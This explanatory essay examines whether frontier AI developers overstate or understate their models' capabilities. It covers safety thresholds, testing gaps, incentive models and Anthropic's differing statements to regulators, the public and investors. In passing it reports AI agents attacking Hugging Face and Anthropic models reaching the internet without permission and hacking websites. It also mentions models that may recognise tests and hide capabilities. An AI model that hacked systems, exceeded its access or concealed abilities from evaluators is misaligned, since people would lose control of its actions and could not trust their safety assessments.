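# Do frontier AI developers overstate or understate what their models can do?

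## What developers report, and what would count as bias

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They test their own models and choose which results to publish, so most of what outsiders know about the risks comes from the developers, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) pointed out. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, giving its test results and their safety judgements. Some also publish periodic risk reports, in which they argue for their own estimates of how large the risks from their models are. Critics accuse the companies both of exaggerating danger, which makes a product look powerful, and of playing it down, which saves money and time.

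Within two days in November 2026, Anthropic gave grounds for accusing it of both understating and overstating what its models can do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares the two documents involved. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the company's threshold for AI-driven research, roughly the point at which AI help doubles the pace of AI progress, but added that "this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, the company told investors that the threshold had been met.

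Both statements can be true. Anthropic based the determination in the prospectus on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, whereas the system card describes one existing model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows for this because a doubling that the company can "observe or expect" is enough. Two statements may also seem to conflict when a company calls a model dangerous because it helps ordinary criminals, but places it below a threshold meant for catastrophes. Judging bias requires comparing each statement with the best available evidence about the same model, ability and date, so a conflict between two statements is not by itself evidence of bias in either. A developer overstates when it reports a model as more capable, and so often as more dangerous, than that evidence supports. It understates when it reports less capability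 than the evidence supports, whether by giving a low score, interpreting results leniently or saying nothing.

### Thresholds and what crossing one costs

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that, ideally, if a measure of risk reaches a set level, the protections must reach a matching one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. A threshold verdict is a developer's statement that a model has reached a threshold, has not reached it, or might have.

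Anthropic sets its thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Policy | Threshold | Ability that defines it | What the developer plans in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | CB-1: known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, constant searches for ways around the filters, security controls |
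| | CB-2: novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise take one of a few hundred leading specialists | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on the likeliest threats |
| | AI research | Models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review |
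| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Significantly widens existing routes to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards before release; security controls during development |
| | Critical | Opens a new route to severe harm, without ready precedent | Safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Critical capability levels, for example in weapons of mass destruction | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security for the model's weights; limits on deployment |

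The Google wording is as METR quoted it in December 2025. OpenAI still cited its April 2025 text in September 2026, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a new version was coming.

A Critical rating appears to place a heavy burden on OpenAI, because the duties it triggers begin before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model at that level, in cybersecurity. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's safety requirements slow releases and that it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that a pause in training in September came "at a real competitive cost". The Critical threshold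 does not explain all of these burdens. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the company's new urgency both to the early evidence about Astra and to the July incident in which OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic's obligations are looser than they once were. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. At CB-2, it recommends that the industry adopt protections that would probably defeat even well-resourced attackers, while its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses.

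The AI research threshold has greater consequences because a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable" under the policy. Anthropic must then get outside review if its public risk report omits important material, and it must delay development if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, some weeks after the November filing, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the threshold; chief executive Dario Amodei presented it as a voluntary move to a higher standard.

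Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, so a finding that a model can break into well-defended systems triggers duties at OpenAI that it does not trigger under Anthropic's policy. OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

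### Four places where distortion can enter

A developer can distort a test score, a verdict on whether a model crosses a threshold, or the public description of either. It can also distort the overall picture by leaving something out.

Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do through tools, prompting, repeated attempts or further training. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a substantial shortfall was low.

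The format of a test can matter as much. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how OpenAI reported its model o3's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Readers of OpenAI's report would therefore have missed o3's improvement over o1. SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder format only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI's choice of format isn't evidence that it meant to hide anything.

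Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement as well as test scores, so two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts from the same scores. OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, and within four weeks it was asserting that Astra had that ability. Judgement matters more as tests become less conclusive. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their policies used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Reed and colleagues read three model reports and found none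 in which the developer specified what result would overturn its conclusion.

Descriptions of a verdict vary with the audience, and press coverage changes them further. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article on the prospectus, announces an alarm over AI able to improve itself in its headline, but the text explains that Anthropic's determination does not mean AI has gained that ability. The developer is responsible for the sentence in the prospectus, but not for a headline like this.

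Omission is the hardest of the four to catch, since every published figure may be correct. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on one of the six. Reports can also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's risk reports have to cover an internal model only if it could pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports. Developers can have a legitimate reason to withhold information. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made a METR study of the company harder to check, but argued that publishing the details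 would show others how to go faster.

### Why understating capability overstates safety

Developers increasingly defend their decisions with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, a safety case typically rests on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that protections would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. A case that relies on inability will understate the risk if the tests miss a dangerous skill. For example, a model that wrongly seems too weak to help a poisoner would seem safe without any protections.

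Understating a model's capability is less closely linked to overstating its safety once the developer acknowledges a dangerous ability and relies on safeguards. An underestimate then no longer determines whether safeguards are needed, although safeguards built for a weaker model may fail against a stronger one. Overstating capability does not necessarily mean understating safety either, because a company that exaggerates what its model can do may also exaggerate how well it has contained the model.

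### Bias, error and deceit

One mistaken report proves little. If testers read a model's ability a few points too high in one report and a few too low in the next, that is random error, and it averages out over many reports. Reporting bias is error that leans one way across many reports. A simple formula shows how it can arise without any intent:

score = true ability − elicitation shortfall + random error

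Random error can make a model look more or less capable than it is, but weak testing can only make it look less capable, because testing cannot create ability the model lacks. Averaging over more reports reduces the random error but not this shortfall. Honest but hurried testing therefore tends to understate what models can do. Other faults lead to overstatement. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a model may recite answers it could not have worked out, and a high score on written questions may be a poor guide to how useful the model is in a laboratory.

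Bias in a developer's published reports does not show that the developer is deceiving anyone. Deceit requires someone at the company to make a statement they know is misleading. An honest team will still produce biased reports if it rechecks its alarming results more carefully than its reassuring ones.

### What it would mean for one distortion to dominate

Overstatement or understatement could "dominate" by being more frequent, being larger, or doing more harm, and the answer can depend on which is meant. Suppose ten reports cover a test marked out of 100. Seven overstate a model's ability by two points each, and three understate it by ten points each. Overstatement is more frequent, but understatement is larger, at 30 points in total against 14. Harm depends on whether an error changed a decision, which neither the counts nor the totals show. If one of the three understated models belonged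 above a threshold, the public went without safeguards it should have had. If all three were far below the threshold, the understatement may have done no harm, and the worst damage may have come from an overstatement that kept a useful model from people who needed it.

All of these measures need a true value for comparison, and usually nobody has one. Passing a test can show that a model has an ability, but failing one is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The models may add to the difficulty. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes. The most useful thing to know would be uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. For weapons, researchers can measure uplift only on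 harmless substitute tasks.

The thresholds that models are measured against also change. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It revised the CB-2 threshold in May. In July it revised the AI research threshold, which it conceded "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Access to a company's private data reduces uncertainty about its models but doesn't remove it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is based on a high-access review, meaning an outside assessment that uses a developer's non-public data, documents or staff. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives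 METR's estimate of the pace of progress as about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which falls well inside that range, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the company understated what its models can do.

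## The incentives to overstate and to understate

When readers have no true value to check a developer's claims against, they often rely on the developer's motives instead. A motive suggests which errors would benefit the developer, and so where to look for them, but it can't show that a given report is wrong.

### Danger as a sales pitch

AI companies can have an incentive to overstate their models' dangers, because a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful, and power is what they sell. In *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, April 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She points to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous. OpenAI later released it, and by her account the only result was more curiosity about what the company was building. She suspects something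 similar in Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model to a few vetted companies while it prepared to sell shares. She also cites research going back to the 1940s, which found that people persuade educated or sceptical audiences better when they admit the weaknesses of their own argument. A company that admits its models are dangerous may therefore win trust for its other claims.

Olson concedes that she can't judge the Mythos warnings without insight into the model. She has firmer evidence against the companies' predictions of mass unemployment, including a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% of businesses reported that AI had no effect on employment over three years. But those predictions are about the economy, so even if they prove wrong, they don't show that a developer inflated a test result. GPT-2 is a more relevant example because OpenAI called a specific model too dangerous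 and then released it without apparent harm, though this is one case from 2019.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the risks may be real and the warnings may still work as advertising, "intentional or not". Companies that hope for trillion-dollar share sales need investors to believe the technology is worth the money, and a technology that could end civilisation may seem valuable enough. This argument is hard to refute, since proof of sincerity doesn't count against it. But it is little help in judging whether the warnings are accurate, because a true warning would advertise the product just as well as an exaggerated one. Serazio also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, and the advertisements he describes offer help with book clubs and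 eulogies. So if fear sells AI, it probably sells it to investors and corporate buyers more than to households.

Other critics suspect that the companies want to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, or that they want favourable regulation. Alexander (2026) rejects all these theories in the blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, but says the regulatory one is the most popular. On that theory, if AI is too dangerous for general use, governments might trust only a few large, well-connected companies with it and ban everyone else. This makes some economic sense, because much of the cost of testing a model is the same however many customers it has. A rule that requires testing therefore hurts a small company more than a large one, and an incumbent could gain from the rule even while complaining about the expense.

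But an incumbent can't be sure that the restrictions will fall on its rivals. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the US government barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners on 12 June 2026, citing national security, and lifted the ban on 30 June. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own warnings prompted the order, but the company could not sell the model to much of the world during that time because officials thought it was dangerous.

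Alexander's main reply is that people with nothing to sell share the worry. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, began warning the public in 2023, and that Hinton left Google to do so.

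He also argues that the leaders who now give these warnings gave them before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he already worried publicly about an arms race between developers. The policy adviser he hired that year, Page Hedley, proposed a coalition of AI companies to OpenAI's executives. Hedley later recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money.

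This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence about whether a system card is accurate. The researchers in the survey were judging what AI might do one day, and they could hold that view and still think a current model's scores are inflated. Sincere fear might even lead a team to overstate what its model can do, if the team expects danger and treats an ambiguous result as confirmation.

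The newsletter Big Technology replied in September 2026 that the warnings would make terrible marketing. Politicians had used the latest ones, from Anthropic researchers, to call for hearings and pauses, just when Anthropic and OpenAI needed rapid growth to justify their valuations before going public. This is a strong objection to the idea that the whole industry is running a campaign, but a weaker one when a single company makes claims about a single model. A pause on new data centres would hurt every developer, whereas a company known for the most powerful model keeps the customers it wins. The latest warnings also came from employees, whose interests differ from their employer's. Big Technology notes that people who speak out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it doesn't think this invalidates what they say.

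### What a bad result costs

Developers have an incentive to understate what their models can do, because the developer that tests a model also pays for the safeguards if the result is worrying. At every stage, it can easily get a lower result. A team can skip a round of further training, accept a reassuring score without repeating the test, or call a borderline result inconclusive. Most of these choices also save time, so a manager who cares only about the release date will tend to favour them.

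Capability thresholds strengthen the incentive to understate because developers face all the added requirements at once when a model crosses one. The incentive is therefore strongest for borderline models, where the evidence is also most open to interpretation. Competition adds to it, since a rival that interprets similar evidence leniently can release first.

Weak tests can leave developers room to overstate or understate what their models can do. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the highest grade for risk assessment among nine companies was a C+, which went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta received a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four failed. The index ranked OpenAI first in this category because the company ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The institute is a think tank that campaigns on AI risk,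 so it is not neutral, but seven researchers and governance experts decided the rankings.

These grades measure the quality of the companies' practices, so they suggest that a developer could miss or play down an ability but don't show that any published score was too low. The reviewers also had to rely on public data and on what the companies told them, according to NDTV, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. Reviewers can lower a company's grade for not disclosing information, but they can't tell from this what the information would have shown.

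A developer can also avoid having to add costly safeguards by changing the rule that requires them. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the index's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. A company that raises its own threshold has less need to understate what its model can do, because it can publish an accurate high score and explain that the score no longer triggers new safeguards.

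Defenders of the developers answer that concealment is risky, because many employees see the results and some will give up a lot of money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although, as Alexander recounts, the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. A manager who wanted to hide an alarming result would have to rely on colleagues like these to stay silent. Incidents can also expose an ability that a developer has played down. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI would have struggled to describe them as harmless. Laws such as California's SB 53 also make concealment riskier.

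These deterrents work best against outright falsification. By Alexander's account, none of the departures he lists involved a hidden test result. Perhaps there was little to reveal, or understatement may mostly take forms that nobody inside a company considers concealment, such as never running a test. The fines SB 53 allows are trivial for companies that hope for trillion-dollar share sales. Incidents expose an understated ability only after someone has used it. For biological weapons, waiting for an incident would defeat the purpose of having a threshold.

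### Claims that readers can check, and claims they can't

Developers can have incentives to overstate and to understate at the same time, because they have more than one audience. Reporting strong capabilities appeals to buyers, but it also brings burdens from regulators or under the developer's own policy. Economists have studied how much a listener should believe an informed speaker with a stake in the answer, and their conclusions differ greatly depending on whether the listener can check the speaker's claims.

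*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who may be vague or silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify any statement afterwards. Suppose he sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number, even if no law requires him to.

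Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his data but can't misreport it. It found that the result depends on the buyer being able to detect when the salesman is withholding something and to take in everything he could show her. If she can absorb only a few of his many results, he can show her the most favourable ones, and she should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. Most readers of a long system card are in this position.

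Readers of a capability report should suspect that a missing result is unfavourable to the developer, but what counts as unfavourable depends on the reader. A customer who finds no coding score should suspect that the model codes badly, while a regulator who finds no result for a bioweapons test should suspect that the model did well. This inference works only if the reader knows that the developer has the result. When some developers haven't run the test, one with an alarming score can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. This gives developers a reason not to test, or at least not to announce their tests in advance.

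Claims of strength are also easier to check than claims of weakness. A developer can prove that its model finds software flaws by publishing the flaws, and a customer can try the model on her own work. But a model may fail a test only because the testing was weak. Grossman's reasoning therefore applies more to boasts about ordinary abilities than to reassurances that a model lacks an ability. It also applies less to boasts about weapons-related abilities, because publishing the proof would be dangerous.

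*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when a listener can't check an informed speaker's claims, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. In the most informative outcome, the listener is better off the closer the two parties' interests are. To see why exact figures aren't credible, suppose a model's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and its developer always wants a regulator to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. If the regulator trusted exact figures, the developer would subtract 10 every time, so the regulator can't trust them.

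A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low", which covers 0 to 70, or "high", which covers 70 to 100, and the regulator acts on the middle of the range, 35 or 85. If the model is at 70, the developer wants the regulator to believe 60, which is 25 points from both figures, so it has no preference between the two words. It prefers "low" for a weaker model and "high" for a stronger one, so it has no reason to lie. But "low" covers more than two thirds of the scale, so the regulator learns less from it than from "high". If the developer wanted to shift the regulator's belief by 25 points or more, even this two-word report would not be credible. A threshold verdict is similarly coarse, though a company's policy fixes its categories in advance.

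Most claims by AI developers fall somewhere between these two cases, because outsiders can sometimes check some of them, with effort. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) analyses this middle ground. A speaker can misreport but has some reason not to, such as penalties if an audit catches him, the effort of manipulating the figures, or a dislike of lying. When he wants to seem better than he is, he almost always inflates his claims. Listeners expect this and discount what he says, so on average he doesn't fool them. He keeps inflating because they would discount an honest claim too.

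### A worked example

A small calculation can combine the reward for strength with the cost of crossing a threshold. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any company. Let *c* be a model's true capability and *r* the capability that the developer reports:

payoff = b × r − K (only if r reaches T) − d × (r − c)²

Here b is what each reported point earns from buyers and investors, T is the threshold at which safeguards are due, and K is the cost of those safeguards. The last term is the cost of misreporting. It rises with the square of the error, so it is small for slight distortions but grows quickly. Kartik gives a squared cost like this as an example. The values used here are b = 2, d = 0.1, K = 90 and T = 100.

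Far below the threshold, each extra reported point earns 2 and adds 0.2 × (r − c) to the cost of misreporting. The two are equal when the report is 10 points too high, so the developer overstates by 10. Once true capability reaches 90, overstating by 10 would trigger the safeguards. The developer can report just under 100, for a payoff of about 200 − 0.1 × (100 − c)², or it can still overstate by 10 and pay for the safeguards, for a payoff of 2 × (c + 10) − 90 − 10, which is 2c − 80. Both options yield 160 at a true capability of 120. Below that, the developer prefers to stay under the threshold.

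| True capability | Best payoff below 100 | Best payoff at 100 or more | Report | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 170 | 70 | 90 | 10 too high |
| 95 | 197.5 | 110 | Just under 100 | About 5 too high |
| 110 | 190 | 140 | Just under 100 | About 10 too low |
| 119 | 163.9 | 158 | Just under 100 | About 19 too low |
| 125 | 137.5 | 170 | 135 | 10 too high |

With the same motives throughout, the developer overstates models whose capability is below 100, though by less and less as capability rises from 90 to 100. It understates models between 100 and 120, and overstates those above 120. The largest understatement is √(K/d) − b/(2d), which here is 30 − 10 = 20. If safeguards cost 10 or less, the developer never understates.

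Stricter checking reduces exaggeration proportionally more than understatement. If the penalty for misreporting quadruples, to d = 0.4, the usual exaggeration falls from 10 points to 2.5, but the largest understatement falls only from 20 to 12.5. The formula also penalizes errors in both directions equally, which probably makes the penalty for understating too high, since a low score can easily come from light testing. If the penalty for understating is half that for overstating, with d = 0.05 for reports below the truth, the developer keeps its reported score under the threshold until true capability reaches almost 125.

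Understatement can do harm even when it deceives nobody, because a threshold in a developer's own policy takes effect only when the developer finds that a model has reached it. The example assumes that readers believe what they read, but in Kartik's analysis, investors who knew about the habitual 10-point exaggeration would subtract it. Sceptical outsiders may likewise privately add 20 points to a reassuring report, but that won't trigger the safeguards.

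### Three predictions

If incentives of this sort drive reporting, results should cluster just below thresholds, with a gap above them. In the example, no developer reports a figure between 100 and 130, because any developer willing to pay for the safeguards has a much stronger model and also exaggerates its abilities. Such a pattern would be suggestive, but part of it could have innocent causes. A developer might stop improving a dangerous skill before it reached the threshold, or set the threshold just above what it expected its next model to achieve. Developers also issue few verdicts, and their scales differ, so nobody can yet test for clustering as economists would with thousands of tax returns.

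Developers can also be expected to declare a threshold crossed once safeguards become cheap. Suppose a model's true capability is 115 and the threshold is 100. If safeguards cost 90, the developer reports just under 100. If they cost less than 62.5, it reports 125, although the model hasn't changed. A responsible company might show the same timing because it built its safeguards when it saw the threshold approaching. One could tell the two apart by checking whether the test evidence changed when the verdict did.

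OpenAI's verdict on Astra is an imperfect counterexample. The company placed the model at its highest cyber level while the required precautions were still slowing the company's work. But in the example, a developer accepts the burden of precautions when a model is far enough past the threshold, and the Hugging Face attack had made a report of modest capabilities harder to defend.

The remaining prediction is that a developer with separate audiences can overstate to one and understate to the other. Suppose the developer of the model at 115 can report to investors and regulators separately. Investors require no safeguards, so it reports 125 to them. Regulators don't reward strength, so b is zero, and it reports just under 100 to them. It would keep doing this up to a true capability of 130, ten points higher than if it had to give everyone the same report.

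Making every statement public can help keep a developer honest. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), a firm wants bond-raters to think it profitable and its union to think it poor. Neither audience can believe what the firm says privately, but both may be able to believe a public statement, because a lie that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other. For an AI developer, suppose that investors' enthusiasm is worth 5 if the model is strong but only 2 if it is weak, because investors will later be disappointed. Suppose also that avoiding safeguards is worth 5 if the model is weak but only 2 if it is strong, because an incident may follow. In private, the developer gains 2 by overstating a weak model to investors, and 2 by understating a strong one to avoid safeguards. In public, each lie still gains 2 but also loses the 5 that the truth would have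 brought from the other audience, so the developer does better by telling the truth. If avoiding safeguards on a strong model were worth 8, however, the developer would call every model weak, and neither audience could learn anything from its public statements.

Farrell and Gibbons describe how speaking publicly can discipline a speaker with two audiences, but their result depends on both audiences receiving the same statement. Although system cards and share prospectuses are both public, Anthropic's two November documents gave their audiences different statements.

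## What the same company tells different audiences

In the three months or so before its November documents, Anthropic described the dangers of AI to different audiences in noticeably different terms. It published a risk report for specialists and policymakers on 14 August 2026. Amodei published an essay for the general public on 12 September, and the company filed a prospectus for investors on 26 October. The system card of 9 November, which is mainly for users and outside testers, is a fourth document to compare.

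### From "low" risk to a call for a slowdown

As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, the 186-page risk report covers three threats: misaligned models (those that act in ways their developers would reject) in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating for automated research at "low", though with less confidence.

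Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, goes through the misalignment argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic treats each risk as a product of three factors:

risk = chance that it happens × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic argued that its models probably can't do much covertly, that the faults it already knows about cause little expected harm, and that a severe fault that appeared in many situations would very probably have been discovered. It was less confident about faults that appear only in particular contexts. These claims implied that the risk was very low, but Anthropic wrote that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low". The rating rose because the company trusted its own argument less, although its central estimate did not change. Someone who saw only the ratings could easily conclude that Anthropic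 had found its models more dangerous.

Mowshowitz accepts most of the report's conclusions about current models but doubts several of its arguments. For example, Anthropic relies on noticing misbehaviour in its logs. Yet its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The report still left him moderately reassured overall. He also credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose, which counts against the idea that its risk reports are meant only to reassure.

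Four weeks later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

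The essay is consistent with the risk report, because a company can think that this year's risk is low and next year's is unacceptable. Anthropic's misalignment rating covers models that existed in mid-July, whereas Amodei was writing about stronger future models. He also emphasized how much harm a disaster could do, which is only one of the three factors in the rating. Still, a policymaker who had read only the August ratings would have had little reason to expect Anthropic's chief executive to call for a slowdown in September.

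| Document | Main readers | On catastrophic risk | On certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report, 14 August | Specialists and policymakers | "Low" from misaligned models and from automated research | Central argument points to "very low" for misalignment; rating raised one step for uncertainty |
| Essay, 12 September | The public and rival developers | Misaligned agents could do damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars within six to 12 months | Amodei is convinced that progress must slow |
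| Prospectus, 26 October | Investors | Advanced AI without suitable safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Presented as a concern that people inside and outside the company have raised, with no probability attached |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Users and outside testers | Anthropic does not consider this particular model to have met the AI research threshold | "This assessment is uncertain" |

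Comparing a company's messages can show that they differ, but not which of them is accurate. The table would look the same if Amodei had exaggerated in September, if Anthropic had been too reassuring in August, or if both had been right about different things. New information also came out between the documents, when OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack in late August.

Amodei himself conceded that although Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read this as an admission that a long document can still be incomplete. The prospectus, which drew attention mostly for its length, could be incomplete too.

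### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which includes the prospectus that investors read. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or about 28%. The filing from SpaceX, a rival AI developer that went public in June, had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, or at most 15%.

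The risk factors section had grown since September, but more slowly than the rest of the document. Reuters reviewed an earlier version in which risk factors took up 80 of 261 pages, or 31%, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. By late October, Anthropic had added 13 pages on risk and 61 on everything else.

The sentence from Anthropic's SEC filing that made headlines says that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concern, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is that "sufficiently advanced" AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say in this sentence whether it shares the concern. It also doesn't give a probability,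 although Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

The company was blunter about weapons, telling investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also admitted that its safeguards were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

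Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the filing "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He said the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

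Nolan and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies selling shares, few of which mention the end of humanity. Mowshowitz was writing for readers who already knew what Anthropic says elsewhere, and comparing against those other statements is more useful for judging whether the company changes its message for investors.

On extinction, the evidence supports Mowshowitz, because Amodei's own estimate is far more alarming than a sentence about concerns that others have raised. But Anthropic didn't soften everything. In August it had argued that its models' ability to recognise tests only partly undermined its safety assessments. In the version of the prospectus that Reuters saw, it called the same problem "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The two descriptions are compatible, but investors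 got the gloomier one. Anthropic was also open about being unusual. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes its claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company".

### Why a long list of risks reveals little about belief

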